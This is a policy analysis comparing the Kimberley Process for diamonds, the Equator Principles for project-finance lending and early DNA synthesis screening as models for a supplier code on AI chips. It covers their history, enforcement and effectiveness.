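In the 1990s, rebels in Angola and Sierra Leone partly funded their wars with diamonds. Grant (2012), in *The Kimberley Process at ten*, cites estimates that UNITA, the Angolan rebel movement, earned as much as $700 million a year from them, and that the Revolutionary United Front in Sierra Leone earned $125 million a year at its peak. The UN Security Council imposed sanctions on diamonds from Angola in 1998 and from Sierra Leone in 2000, but smugglers could evade them simply by carrying the rebels' diamonds over a border and selling them as another country's. The Council of the European Union acknowledged in *Council Regulation (EC) No 2368/2002* (2002) that such sanctions had neither kept the stones out of legitimate trade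 nor ended the fighting.

Global Witness published a report on diamond companies' dealings with UNITA in December 1998. Another campaigning organisation, Partnership Africa Canada, published one on Sierra Leone in January 2000, and two months later a UN panel named politicians and traders who had helped UNITA evade sanctions. A consumer boycott began to look possible. South Africa, which feared for its own mines, invited governments, companies and campaigners to Kimberley in May 2000, and in July the industry founded the World Diamond Council to represent it in the talks. After more than a dozen meetings, ministers adopted the scheme in Interlaken, Switzerland, in November 2002, and it took effect on 1 January 2003.

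### Did a dominant company speed things up?

De Beers sold roughly 60% of the world's rough diamonds by value at the time, down from about 80% in the 1980s. Nvidia has a comparable lead in AI chips. People often credit De Beers's dominance for the speed of the agreement, which is plausible. Suppose a scandal costs the industry $500 million in lost demand. A company with 60% of the market loses $300 million, while a dealer with 1% loses $5 million and may earn more than that from cheap rebel stones. The big company therefore has a reason to refuse those stones even if nobody else does.

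De Beers moved early. In October 1999 it stopped buying Angolan diamonds on the open market, and in 2000 it began to guarantee that its stones did not come from rebels. It also had unusual power over its customers, because it sold to about a hundred chosen dealers, known as sightholders, and could drop any it caught trading in conflict diamonds.

De Beers had a second motive. For years it had bought stones on the open market, including Angolan ones, to keep them from depressing prices. A ban on rebel diamonds would remove some of that supply at no cost to the company.

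The dominance theory explains the scheme itself less well. De Beers took ten months to respond to the Global Witness report, and governments needed another three years to reach agreement. Only governments could order customs officers to seize a parcel, and those of South Africa, Botswana and Namibia depended heavily on diamonds themselves. The US Congress was also considering its own import controls. There was no similar industry without a dominant firm to compare, but De Beers's position probably better explains why the trade accepted regulation so readily than why governments agreed on it.

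### How a shipment gets its certificate

The scheme's core text, which EU law reproduces as the *Kimberley Process Certification Scheme* (2008), sets minimum standards that each member writes into its own law. Suppose a dealer in Sierra Leone sells a parcel of stones to a buyer in Antwerp.

1. The dealer takes the stones to Sierra Leone's exporting authority and declares that they are not conflict diamonds.
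2. The authority seals them in a tamper-resistant container and issues a numbered certificate, which identifies the shipment and states its weight and value.
3. In Antwerp, officials check the seal and the certificate. Under the Council of the European Union's rules they may open every container or choose which to open on the basis of risk. If the shipment breaks the rules, they detain it.
4. If everything is in order, they confirm receipt to Sierra Leone, so both governments have a record of the same parcel.

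If the Antwerp buyer later sells the stones to a cutter in India, the parcel needs a new EU certificate, and the seller must show that the stones entered the EU lawfully. By then they may be mixed with stones from several other countries and hard to separate by origin. As with ore at the smelter, the early checks matter most, because if an official in the first country certifies a smuggled stone, every later certificate for it will be genuine.

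Members issued about 55,000 certificates in 2006, for exports worth $35.7 billion. That is about three times the value of the diamonds mined that year, because the same stones cross several borders.

Members also publish trade figures every quarter and production figures every half-year. Comparing a country's exports with its production works like the smelter auditor's mass balance. Governments can also compare records with each other. If a country reports sending 100,000 carats to Belgium and Belgium reports receiving 130,000, someone may be forging certificates.

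Finally, members inspect one another. Teams of officials, industry representatives and campaigners visit a country and report on its controls. The core text provides for such visits only when there are credible signs of serious non-compliance and the host consents. In practice the visits became routine, and Grant found that every member had hosted at least one since 2004.

Members take all decisions by consensus, so any one of the 60 can block a proposal. The text also has no set penalties for a country that breaks the rules.

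### What the ban on outsiders changes

Because members may trade rough diamonds only with other members, almost every foreign customer has to insist on a certificate. By 2006, members accounted for about 94% of the official trade in rough diamonds, so a country outside the scheme could legally sell only to the countries that made up the other 6%.

In an invented example, a country exports $300 million of legitimate diamonds a year, and its government could earn another $20 million by certifying rebel stones. If the other members exclude the country, its miners have to smuggle their diamonds out at a 20% discount and lose $60 million a year, or $120 million over two years. Cheating for a year therefore does not pay if the chance of a two-year exclusion is more than one in six. The ban on trade with non-members makes the punishment large enough to deter cheating, but if an ally among the members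 will veto the country's exclusion, the chance is zero and cheating pays.

The ban also gave countries a reason to join, which grew stronger with each new member because the market outside shrank. The European Commission (2002) expected all producing and trading countries to take part, and nearly all did. The Kimberley Process largely solved the problem of suppliers that stay outside, which most voluntary codes never solve. A smuggler can still get around the ban by bribing or deceiving officials in a single member country.

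Refusing diamonds from countries outside the Kimberley Process raised a legal problem. JCK, a US jewellery trade magazine, explained in 2003 that members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) must offer all trading partners the same conditions, so they cannot refuse a product from one country and accept it from another. Eleven WTO members, including the United States, Japan and Israel, asked for a waiver to make their diamond laws legally secure (Rediff (2003)).

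The WTO granted the waiver on 15 May 2003. The White House's *Waiver Concerning the Clean Diamond Trade Act* (2003) lists the provisions of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade that the waiver set aside: equal treatment of trading partners, the ban on import and export prohibitions, and the rule that any such restrictions must apply to all countries alike. The waiver covers only measures against countries outside the Kimberley Process. It ran until the end of 2006, and WTO members have since renewed it.

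Some trade lawyers thought a WTO waiver was unnecessary, because existing exceptions arguably already allowed the ban. But Congress wrote the US law to take effect only once the president had certified that a waiver or a suitable Security Council decision was in force. Governments wanted explicit permission before refusing to trade with non-members, even though they were acting together against a trade that funded wars.

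### The industry's guarantee for later sales

Government certificates cover only rough diamonds, so polished stones can cross borders without them. The World Diamond Council therefore created a system of warranties in which each seller, up to the retailer, states on the invoice that the diamonds come from legitimate sources and are not conflict diamonds.

EU law gives some force to this self-regulation by rough-diamond traders, whereas Responsible Care had no such government backing. A trade body that wants official recognition must make its members guarantee each sale in writing, keep their invoices for three years and hire an independent auditor to check them. It must also expel serious offenders and publicise the expulsion. In return, an exporter that belongs to a recognised body may be able to prove lawful import with a signed declaration. If a body breaks the rules, the Commission can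 remove it from the list of recognised bodies.

The warranties have the same weakness as the conflict-minerals questionnaire, because a seller may just repeat what its own supplier promised. An auditor can confirm that the invoices exist, but if the first warranty is false, the later ones will be too.

### Who the members have shut out

Customs officers catch some illegal shipments. In a 2006 survey that Grant cites, half of all members had recorded at least one breach since 2003. The EU reported 26 and Sierra Leone 16. EU authorities seized about $1.5 million of stones from 2003 to 2006, a tiny fraction of the legal trade. Seizures this small could mean either that there was little illegal trade or that inspectors missed most of it.

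Punishing a government is harder, though the first attempt, in 2004, went well. A review team found that officials in the Republic of the Congo could not explain where the country's diamond exports came from. The country has few deposits, and people in the trade had long suspected it of passing on stones from Angola and from its larger neighbour, the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The other members suspended the country, which accepted the decision, reformed its controls and returned in November 2007.

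Venezuela failed to submit statistics and did little to stop smuggling into Guyana and Brazil. In late 2008, under informal pressure, it announced that it would suspend its own exports. This spared the other members a fight over expulsion, but reports of smuggling continued.

In Zimbabwe the government itself was responsible for the violence. Thousands of small-scale miners had rushed to the Marange diamond fields after a discovery in 2006, and in 2008 soldiers and police drove them out. *The Lion that Didn't Roar* (Davidson 2016) puts the civilian casualties in the hundreds. In 2009 a review team recommended suspending Zimbabwe, but members could not agree and settled for a plan under which the country would stop exporting Marange stones until a monitor approved its controls.

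The plan soon broke down. In March 2011 the scheme's chair, Mathieu Yamba of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, told Zimbabwe that it could export immediately. The United States threatened to act against buyers because a state company under US sanctions was a partner in the mines (Rukuni (2011), in *Zimbabwe diamonds saga takes another twist*). At a meeting in Kinshasa that June, the chair again endorsed sales without consensus, and the campaigners walked out. In November the members agreed to let exports resume. Under a consensus rule, the outcome depends heavily on what happens when members disagree, and here the chair had decided that Zimbabwe could sell.

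The Central African Republic received the longest punishment. Members stopped its exports in June 2013, after the Seleka rebel coalition had overthrown the government. From 2016 they allowed sales from districts that met conditions such as government control and the absence of rebels, and by 2019 eight had qualified. They lifted the remaining restrictions in November 2024. The International Peace Information Service, which belongs to the scheme's coalition of campaigners, concludes in *Kimberley Process lifts conflict diamonds embargo on the Central African Republic* that the embargo did not stop smuggling or the funding of armed groups. Miners received lower prices, and many switched to gold, which was not under embargo and increasingly funded the conflict. Dodd-Frank had a similar effect in Congo.

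The Central African Republic's government had a case for readmission because it had regained most of the main towns. The UN General Assembly's *Los diamantes como factor que contribuye a los conflictos* (2025), a draft resolution, welcomed the decision to readmit the country and noted that it came with a year of extra vigilance. Many delegates stood and cheered, according to JCK's *Kimberley Process Lifts Embargo on Central African Republic*. The scheme now classes no country's stones as conflict diamonds, but rebels were still robbing mines and fighting for control of them. IPIS doubts that the members will ever impose another embargo.

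The two countries that members firmly excluded could not resist. The Republic of the Congo accepted its suspension, and the Central African Republic's government had just fallen. Zimbabwe, which had supporters, remained a member.

### Which conflicts count

The scheme defines conflict diamonds as rough diamonds that rebel movements or their allies use to finance wars against legitimate governments. The definition fit Angola and Sierra Leone well, but it does not cover a government that kills miners, so Zimbabwe's defenders could argue that Marange stones were not conflict diamonds.

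The two organisations that had done most to expose the trade in conflict diamonds both left the scheme. Global Witness left in December 2011, citing the scheme's failures over Zimbabwe, Venezuela and Côte d'Ivoire. Partnership Africa Canada, by then called IMPACT, left in 2017 and said that the certificates gave consumers false confidence. Other campaigners stayed to press for change from inside.

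African producers defend the narrow definition, saying that judging the conduct of governments would infringe their sovereignty. Feriel Zerouki, then president of the World Diamond Council, also defended it, arguing that treaties refer to "non-state armed groups" and do not use the term "state actors". With a broader definition, the scheme would also have attracted far fewer members in 2002, because they would have had to let other governments judge their armies.

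Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 made the dispute much worse. Russia is the largest producer of rough diamonds, with about 30% of world output by value in 2025, and its stones still carry valid certificates. The UK government's *UK statement following Kimberley Process Plenary in Dubai* (2024) accuses Russia of abusing the consensus rule to block discussion of the war. A Russian delegate told the UN that Western countries were sabotaging cooperation for geopolitical ends (Africanews, *UN assembly adopts resolution supporting ongoing efforts to eliminate blood diamonds trade*, 2024).

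Unable to act through the scheme, the EU and the other G7 members imposed their own bans on Russian diamonds from 2024. The bans also cover larger Russian stones cut in a third country, currently those above half a carat. A Kimberley certificate is little help in identifying these stones because it does not follow them through polishing. The EU therefore planned to make tracing back to the mine compulsory, but in 2024, after De Beers and others had asked for more time, it delayed the start from September to March 2025 (Freedman (2024), in *EU adds key exemptions to Russian diamond sanctions*). It later delayed the start again. The G7 countries can act alone because so many buyers of diamond jewellery live there. But Russia can still sell elsewhere, so this smaller, stricter club has the problem with outsiders that the Kimberley Process had mostly solved.

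### The deadlock of 2025 and 2026

At the November 2025 meeting in Dubai, members considered an African proposal to extend the definition of conflict diamonds to cover militias, mercenaries, criminal networks and private security companies, but not governments' own forces. According to JCK's *Kimberley Process Meeting Ends With “Everybody Frustrated”* (2025), 30 countries supported it. The EU, the UK, Canada, Australia, Switzerland and Ukraine blocked it because they wanted violence by states to count as well. The existing definition, which is narrower than either side wanted, therefore stayed in force.

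Hans Merket, a researcher at IPIS, told JCK that the EU would never accept a new definition of conflict diamonds in a scheme that certified Russian diamonds as conflict-free. But African producers complained that the EU was bypassing the scheme with its own rules (Rapaport's *African Group Names Countries That Blocked New Conflict-Diamond Definition*), and they needed consumers' confidence while diamond revenues were falling. The meeting also failed to choose a chair for 2026, although India later took the job.

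The next meeting, in New Delhi, ended on 4 December 2026 without agreement on a new definition of conflict diamonds. Ronnie VanderLinden, the new president of the World Diamond Council, had asked for "a decision on two words", and his organisation will press Ghana, the chair for 2027, to take up the issue (IDEX Online's *KP Again Fails to Agree on New Conflict Diamond Definition*). Members did agree on the secretariat's funding and budget, on what to do if there is no vice-chair, and on Armenia as chair for 2028. They blocked Ukraine's attempt to put diamond revenues and armed conflict on the agenda, and failed for the fourth year running to agree on a closing statement (EUalive's *EU criticises Kimberley Process paralysis over Russian diamonds after New Delhi plenary* (2026)).

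Members agree on little beyond the ban on outside trade, but the routine work continues. Participants filed 54 annual reports for 2025, and the monitoring group finished six reports on review visits. The ban keeps working because customs officers do not need a new consensus every year to check certificates.

### How much of the trade was in conflict diamonds?

De Beers told the US Congress in 2000 that conflict diamonds had made up 3.7% of world production by value in 1999, or $255 million out of $6.8 billion. Campaigners used figures of up to 15%. Both estimates could be roughly right for different years. UNITA's $700 million would have been about a tenth of world production in the mid-1990s, but by 1999 UNITA had lost some of its richest mines.

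Later estimates of the share of conflict diamonds are much lower. Davidson cites the Kimberley Process's own figure of less than 1%. In 2013 South Africa's mining minister said that 99% of diamonds were conflict-free (SAnews' *Kimberly Process reforms to curb conflict diamond trade* (2013)), and the industry has claimed 99.8%. All of these figures come from people with an interest in a low number, and official statistics miss undeclared smuggled stones. The definition of a conflict diamond also lowers the estimates, because it excludes diamonds from Marange.

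The fall also began too early for the scheme to have caused most of it. Sierra Leone's war ended in January 2002 and Angola's that April, while the first Kimberley certificates date from 2003. Once the rebels stopped fighting, their diamonds no longer counted as conflict diamonds, regardless of border controls. Sanctions and De Beers's withdrawal may have helped weaken UNITA, but military defeat was probably more important.

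The scheme's defenders can still make a reasonable case. Sierra Leone's legal diamond exports rose from about $10 million in 2000 to more than $140 million in 2005, which gave its government income that smugglers would otherwise have taken. Peace accounts for some of that rise, and the certificates probably do too. Grant argues that the scheme made it much harder for rebels to reach the world market and strengthened weak governments' control over their mines. The scheme may also have discouraged later rebels from relying on diamonds, though this is hard to test. There is better evidence that it brought legal trade under control than that it ended any war.

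### De Beers and the competition authorities

In December 2001, while De Beers was helping to design the scheme, it agreed to buy $800 million of rough diamonds a year for five years from its largest rival, the Russian state-controlled producer Alrosa. This was about half of Alrosa's output. The European Commission sent the companies its formal objections in January 2003, the month the Kimberley Process took effect. It was concerned that Alrosa would no longer compete fully with De Beers and that other buyers would lose an alternative source.

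De Beers offered to reduce its purchases from Alrosa to $600 million in 2006, $500 million in 2007 and $400 million in 2008, and to buy nothing after that. In February 2006 the Commission made the offer legally binding, without ruling on whether the companies had broken the law. Alrosa, which wanted to keep selling to De Beers, persuaded a lower EU court to annul the decision in 2007, but the European Court of Justice reinstated it in 2010. In the United States, De Beers pleaded guilty in 2004 to fixing the price of industrial diamonds and paid a $10 million fine.

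The Commission also represents the EU in the Kimberley Process, so it was working with De Beers there while dismantling the company's deal with Alrosa. It did not object to every restriction De Beers imposed, and it rejected an Antwerp dealer's complaint about how the company chose its sightholders. The Alrosa deal reduced competition between the two largest producers and did nothing to keep rebel stones off the market. The Kimberley Process also removed some supply, and De Beers may well have welcomed the effect on prices, but governments had written that restriction into law and applied it to every seller.

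## The Equator Principles: banks applying one standard to project borrowers

The 126 banks and other lenders that have signed the Equator Principles finance a large project, such as a dam, a mine or a pipeline, only if it meets common environmental and social standards. Together they have accepted the risk that comes with turning down a borrower. The bank loses business, unlike a phone maker that drops a smelter, and another bank may well lend the money. Because the code is for vetting customers, it is closer to what AI chip suppliers would have to do than the conflict-minerals or diamond schemes are.

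### Project finance and shared loans

In project finance, a company that wants to build a pipeline, for example, sets up a separate company to borrow the money, build the pipeline and repay the lenders from the pipeline's earnings. If the project fails, the lenders can seize the pipeline but have little or no claim on the parent company. *Banking on sustainability?* (Carbonell, 2005), an Oxford master's thesis on the first two years of the Equator Principles, reports that debt typically covers 70% of such a project's costs, compared with 30–35% at a listed company. Lenders therefore examine the project closely and can sometimes influence its design.

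Project finance is a small part of banking, but the projects are large. *The Equator Principles* (Weber and Acheta, 2016) reports that banks made $197.5 billion of these loans in 2012 and that about half of the projects cost more than $1 billion each.

Few banks want to make such a large loan to one pipeline, so several usually share it in a syndicate. The lead arrangers investigate the project, negotiate the terms and monitor the borrower, while the other banks only contribute money. Banks that normally compete for customers therefore have to agree on one contract with the borrower.

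### Campaigns against individual banks

In the late 1990s, campaigners began to target the banks financing controversial projects. Few people buy anything directly from a pipeline company, but a big retail bank has millions of customers who can leave. The Rainforest Action Network campaigned against Citigroup, and some customers boycotted the bank in 2000. Carbonell interviewed twelve people from banks, campaign groups and public lenders, and concluded that the Equator Principles were mainly a response to the damage such campaigns could do to a bank's reputation.

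The World Bank had come under similar pressure in the late 1980s and had written environmental rules for its own lending, but those rules did not bind private banks. *Self-regulation in sustainable finance* (Contreras, Bos and Kleimeier, 2019) describes how large private banks stepped in when the World Bank withdrew from China's Three Gorges Dam because of the threat to wildlife. The World Bank lost the business without protecting the wildlife.

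Some of the biggest project lenders began drafting common rules in 2002. On 4 June 2003 ten banks, including Citigroup, Barclays, ABN AMRO and Royal Bank of Scotland, announced the Equator Principles in Washington. They adopted the standards of the International Finance Corporation (IFC), the World Bank's arm for lending to private companies, so they didn't have to negotiate their own. The ten founders provided about 30% of the world's project finance. By July 2005 the code had 33 members with more than 80% of the market.

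### What a borrower has to do

The Equator Principles apply to any new project that uses project finance and costs at least $10 million (the minimum was $50 million until 2006). They also cover some ordinary corporate loans, if most of the money is for one project, the loan runs for at least two years, and both the whole loan and the bank's own share are at least $50 million.

Under the current text, Equator Principles (2019), the bank first puts the project in one of three categories. Category A is for projects that could do significant harm that is diverse, irreversible or unprecedented, such as a dam that floods several villages. Category B covers limited harm that is mostly confined to the site and reversible, and category C covers little or no harm.

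The borrower then assesses the likely effects on the environment, workers and local people. It must consult the people affected, set up a way for them to complain, and put at least a summary of the assessment online. In most countries the project has to meet the IFC's standards as well as local law. In 35 rich countries, which the code presumes to have strong laws, local law is the main test.

An independent consultant reviews the assessment of every category A project and of the riskier category B projects. If a project falls short of the standards, the bank and the borrower agree on an action plan. For example, if the borrower building a dam has offered displaced farmers new houses but no land, the plan would commit it to providing the land. The bank can also accept what the code calls a "justified deviation" from the standards.

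These commitments go into the loan contract as covenants, promises the lender can enforce. The borrower reports on them at least once a year, and for riskier projects an outside expert checks the reports. If the borrower breaks a covenant and does not fix the breach within an agreed period, the bank can declare the loan in default. A lender therefore has leverage over its customer for years, whereas a firm that sells a product has much less after delivery.

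The fourth version of the code, in force for all members since October 2020, covers more lending. It lowered the minimum size for corporate loans from $100 million to $50 million (Barrett, Davies and Green, *Equator Principles Association Adopts Equator Principles 4*, 2019) and added some refinancing. It also introduced assessments of climate risk and human rights. Borrowers whose projects will emit more than 100,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year must examine cleaner alternatives and explain why they rejected them. The law firm Milbank warned clients in *The New Equator Principles* (2020) that even projects in the United States could now face the IFC's standards on top of local law.

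The code doesn't rule out any type of project. A coal plant can comply if its owners do the required work, and according to the Equator Principles website, members should assume that any client can comply "with sufficient willingness and time". Outright refusals should therefore be rare. This makes the code easier to follow than one for vetting buyers of dangerous products, because a front company for a forbidden buyer can't fix its problem with an action plan, as a borrower with a poor resettlement plan can.

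### How syndicates spread the standard

The dam's owners put in $300 million and need to borrow $700 million. Suppose ten banks are interested, six that have adopted the code and four that haven't, and none will lend more than $100 million. The four that haven't adopted it can lend at most $400 million, so the other $300 million has to come from at least three of the six that have, and none of those will lend unless the dam meets the standard.

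A borrower cannot apply the standard to only the part of a dam that member banks finance, so the whole project has to comply. The strictest lender whose money the borrower needs therefore sets the terms for all the lenders. Carbonell noted as early as 2005 that the code was becoming the de facto standard for many deals that included banks that had not adopted it.

If three more non-members are interested, the seven can lend $700 million between them, and the borrower no longer needs any member. The same happens if the original four raise their limits to $175 million each. The code constrains this dam only as long as non-members cannot fund the whole loan, and a large market share for members doesn't guarantee that. If non-members had a fifth of a $197.5 billion market, they would still lend about $40 billion a year, enough for more than fifty such dams.

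The interest rate that non-members charge also matters. Suppose compliance would cost the owners $15 million and the seven non-members charge half a percentage point more than the members. On a constant balance of $700 million, the owners would pay an extra $3.5 million a year, so avoiding the code would cost more than complying after a little over four years. If non-members charge the same as members, the owners save the $15 million by avoiding the code. Smelters face the same choice about the conflict-minerals audit.

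The gaps were mostly regional. Weber and Acheta list the 25 biggest arrangers of project finance in 2012, of which 20 were members. The other five were all Asian: State Bank of India (ranked second), Korea Development Bank, ICICI, Axis and Oversea-Chinese Banking. A borrower could probably avoid the code more easily for a power plant in India than for a pipeline in Europe.

Many loans also have only one arranger. In a sample of 3,845 project loans from 2003 to 2014, Contreras and colleagues found an average of 2.26 lead arrangers per loan but a median of one. When a non-member arranges a loan alone, no other arranger can insist on the standard, although any member that joins as an ordinary participant must still insist on it.

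### Which banks joined

*Banking on the equator* (Scholtens and Dam, 2007) compared banks that had adopted the Equator Principles with banks that had not. Adopters were significantly larger and had different social and environmental policies, but were similar in most other respects. Shareholders did not react negatively when banks announced that they were joining. Scholtens and Dam conclude that banks used the code to signal responsible conduct.

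Shareholders may also have reacted calmly because they did not expect the code to cost much. Contreras and colleagues cite the same study as finding that hiring experts and checking a project cost only a tiny fraction of the advisory fee. Shareholders would presumably have been more concerned if they had expected members to turn away a lot of business.

Contreras and colleagues tested whether banks persuade each other to join. Their data has 18,729 observations, each covering one pair of lead arrangers in one year. The pairs come from 761 arrangers, 60 of which had adopted the code by 2014. For each pair, they measured how much of one bank's project lending over the previous five years it had arranged with the other bank. They then estimated how this affected the other bank's chance of joining, allowing for that bank's region, its market share and the size of the market.

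Banks under the most pressure from Equator Principles members were 33% more likely to join than those under the least. Sharing some loans with a member made little difference; the effect came from members that did a large part of their business with the same non-member bank.

One explanation is free riding. In a syndicate of members and non-members, the members have to make sure that someone does the environmental checks, and the non-members benefit without having promised anything. A member that often works with the same non-member has good reason to want it to sign. However, banks that lend together may also be alike in ways the data does not capture, and similar banks might join at similar times without any pressure.

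Public campaigns had an effect too. BankTrack, which monitors banks' lending, publishes a list of "dodgy deals". For a bank of average market share, financing one of these raised the likelihood of joining the Equator Principles in the following year by about 67%. The effect was weaker for bigger banks, and the study's estimates imply that it disappears at a market share of roughly 1.6%. The researchers had expected a stronger effect on bigger banks, because a famous bank makes a better target.

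These pressures did not bring in every bank. Of the 60 adopters in the study, 47 had joined by the end of 2009, and only 13 joined in the next five years.

### Cheaper loans, but little evidence about projects

Members might lose fewer customers if the code benefited borrowers. *Does it pay to be Green?* (Power and Tandja-M., 2025) found that borrowers from member banks pay lower spreads (the interest above the benchmark rate). Their loans also attract more lenders and more support from public development banks. But the paper estimated that other firms would get no discount if a new policy pushed them towards member banks. The benefit seems to go to borrowers that were willing to meet the standard anyway.

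*The Economic Consequences of Firms' Commitment to ESG Practices*, by Amiram, Gavious and colleagues, examines ordinary commercial loans from 2001 to 2007, including those made by the four big US banks that joined in the code's early years ("ESG" stands for environmental, social and governance). It compares how each bank's loans changed after it joined with how loans changed at banks that joined later or never. Spreads, the interest charged above a benchmark rate, fell more at the banks that joined. This was also true for firms that borrowed from the same bank before and after it joined, so cleaner companies switching banks do not fully explain the result.

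After joining, the four banks also included more environmental covenants in their loan contracts, and loans with such covenants were more likely to end early or be renegotiated. Bank of America's contract with NCI Building Systems, for example, had only limited environmental terms before the bank joined and much fuller ones afterwards. Amiram and colleagues also found that the borrowers' environmental performance improved.

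This is encouraging, but most of these loans were not for dams or pipelines. On the projects themselves, Contreras and colleagues wrote in 2019 that no study had shown whether, or how far, the code had advanced sustainable development. Amiram and colleagues have since come closest to an answer, but they studied companies rather than projects. Weber and Acheta concluded from interviews and members' reports that the code had not significantly changed the institutions that finance projects.

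BankTrack's *Tracking the Equator Principles* (2026) examines 37 projects in high-risk sectors such as oil, mining and hydropower that members had financed under the code. For 24 of them, BankTrack could not find evidence of both a consultation process and a way for local people to complain, and for 16 of those it found neither. Some of these processes may exist without being publicly documented, but a complaints procedure that outsiders cannot find is unlikely to help many local people.

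### Disclosure and enforcement

BankTrack's main complaint about disclosure is that outsiders often cannot tell which projects the code covers. Members must publish how many loans they made in each category, sector and region, but they name a project only if the client agrees, so many names never appear. The banks reply that they owe their clients confidentiality, and the code's own text makes an exception for it. Their association did publish a database of project names in 2021, but it went back only to 2020, while BankTrack's own database goes back to 2014.

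The second complaint is that nobody punishes a member that breaks the code. The Equator Principles Association's *Governance Rules* (2022) allowed the association to remove a member only for failing to report or to pay its annual fee. A bank that financed a project in breach of the standards could stay if it filed its report and paid its fee. Under the same rules, the association lacked "the authority or the capacity" to answer complaints about how a member applied the code.

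Campaigners have long wanted a central body to hear such complaints, and 79 organisations called for one in 2019. The association promised to consider the idea, but its chair later ruled it out, according to BankTrack. The banks hold that each member answers for its own conduct and that local people should use the project's own complaints procedure.

Members now face some outside checking. At least once every three years, each must undergo an independent review of a sample of its deals and publish a summary. A new member must pass one before it gains full status. But the code's central office doesn't verify members' reports or how they apply the standards, according to Equator Principles' *Signatories & EPFI Reporting*. It could hardly do so with its present resources. The secretariat has the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, according to Equator Principles' *Our Strategy*, and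 the 126 members pay £7,500 each a year, less than £1 million in total.

The Equator Principles therefore have little more power over their members than Responsible Care had in the 1990s. The main difference is that banks in a syndicate have a direct interest in the checks, because they lend to the same project and will lose money if protests or lawsuits stop it.

### Early worries about antitrust

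Weak enforcement also had a legal advantage. Carbonell's thesis has an appendix on whether the code violated US antitrust law. Two campaigners and a consultant told Carbonell that concern about antitrust was one reason some of the largest North American banks joined late. They also said US banks had resisted European proposals for a formal body with binding standards.

From court cases and regulators' speeches, Carbonell drew up five features of a self-regulation scheme that invite suspicion:

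- The members have similar economic interests.
- They have a lot of market power.
- The scheme is mandatory.
- It has penalties.
- Its members run it secretly or unfairly.

The Equator Principles arguably had the first two, since members controlled 80% of the market. One could argue that members deprived borrowers of a choice about which standards to meet.

Carbonell thought such a case would probably fail because banks outside the code could still join syndicates, membership was voluntary, and members could accept justified deviations. Carbonell does not present the thesis as a proper legal analysis, but the reasoning shows why the code was hard to strengthen. The penalties that campaigners wanted would have added a third suspicious feature to a scheme that arguably already had two, and having members judge each other in private would have added a fourth.

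The banks have since written these limits into their rules. Members working on the same deal may share environmental information, but each must decide independently whether to lend and on what terms. Under the 2022 rules, members were not to coordinate commercial strategy or exclude competitors. The code's website now also bars them from proposing or even contemplating a "collective boycott" of any client, sector or project.

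In the dam example, six members may read the same assessment and apply the same standard, but they are not allowed to agree with each other to refuse. If all six decline separately, the borrower is no better off than if they had agreed. Deciding separately also has a drawback for the banks, because each needs some assurance that the others will refuse, as the suppliers did in the two-supplier game, and can get it only from the published standard and the others' past conduct.

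### Four US banks leave

On 5 March 2024 the Equator Principles website showed that JPMorgan Chase, Citi, Bank of America and Wells Fargo were no longer members. Citi had been one of the ten founders. Barclays, HSBC, Deutsche Bank and Royal Bank of Canada stayed, according to Sierra Club's *Big 4 US Banks Abandon Standards to Protect Environment and Communities* (2024).

The exits followed a reorganisation in which a company, Equator Principles Limited, replaced the loose association of members on 1 January 2024. Saldinger (2024), in *Major US banks leave global environmental and social standards group*, reports that the rules for signatories had also changed. One difference is that the 2022 rules encouraged a bank to join through its parent company, while the current rules, summarised in Equator Principles' *Becoming a Signatory to the EPs*, require a whole banking group to join together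 unless a subsidiary has its own brand and runs itself.

Citi and Wells Fargo both cited the restructuring (Jessop, Binnie and Kerber, 2024, *JPMorgan, Citi, Wells, BoA are no longer signatories to the Equator Principles*). Citi added that its commitment to good practice had not changed, and Wells Fargo said it would consider the code where it thought appropriate. JPMorgan said it had enough expertise of its own and no longer needed to be a member. Bank of America said the code's objectives would remain part of its policy, and stressed that it could make independent decisions about clients.

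The banks were also under political pressure. Republican politicians had suggested that belonging to environmental groups could breach antitrust law, and other large financial firms had already left such groups. JPMorgan's spokesperson said that the bank was "never bound by third-party dictates or approvals", which sounds like a response to the antitrust claim.

The banks may have left because they objected to the restructuring, or the restructuring may just have given them a convenient time to leave. The two explanations are hard to separate, because a company with stricter rules for signatories looks more like the formal body that US banks had resisted twenty years earlier, and the change came when belonging to one was unusually risky politically. Either way, the banks lost only a logo and a vote by leaving, and kept their in-house policies and their clients.

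Membership has fallen since then, but the code has not collapsed, unlike the Net-Zero Banking Alliance, a climate coalition of banks. The Equator Principles had 138 members in January 2023, 130 by June 2025 and 126 a year later. The Nordic bank Nordea left in April 2026. New members, including Germany's Commerzbank in 2025 and the Swedish export credit agency in September 2026, have partly made up for the departures. The members also published guidance for data centre projects in June 2026 (Equator Principles, 2026).

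It is hard to tell whether the four US banks now lend differently, because they no longer have to report under the code. Their departure made it easier to fund a project without any member, especially in the United States, but members still lend there. NatWest Group's *Equator Principles* page lists 45 project finance deals to which the British bank applied the code in 2025. Twenty were in the United States, up from 12 the year before. If one of the departed banks joins such a deal, the project still has to meet the standard.

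## DNA synthesis: suppliers that screen their customers

Drug companies, universities and contract research firms order custom DNA from specialised suppliers, which build the requested sequence chemically and ship it. The same service could help someone make a dangerous virus or toxin. Many of the larger suppliers therefore check both the requested sequence and the customer's identity, under a protocol that competing firms adopted in 2009. DNA synthesis is the closest of the four cases to a code for AI chips, because rival suppliers of a dual-use product, one with both peaceful and harmful uses, vet their buyers. The minerals and diamond schemes vet sources, and banks vet borrowers.

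### How rival standards became one protocol

Legal risk and press attention gave DNA suppliers reasons to screen orders. A 2004 US law set a minimum of 25 years in prison for making the smallpox virus without permission, and defined the virus so broadly that suppliers feared an innocent order could implicate them. In 2006 a *Guardian* reporter bought a small piece of a dangerous virus's DNA by mail order and revealed that many companies did not screen. That summer seven suppliers formed a consortium to agree on checks and lobby for sensible regulation. According to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026), the consortium worked out with the FBI how to report suspicious orders, but it relied on volunteers and eventually became inactive.

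By 2009 the industry was arguing about how strict the checks should be. An association founded by five German firms had drafted a code in which human experts reviewed each order's closest match in a public database, which was thorough but expensive. GeneArt and DNA2.0, two of the largest manufacturers, then proposed a fully automatic comparison with a preselected list of dangerous sequences, which they would update continually. This would be faster and cheaper but would miss more dangerous orders. *Nature* called the dispute a "standards war". Critics objected that the cheaper method was weaker than what many firms already did, and its backers had withdrawn it by September. Without that criticism, other suppliers might have had to lower their standards to compete.

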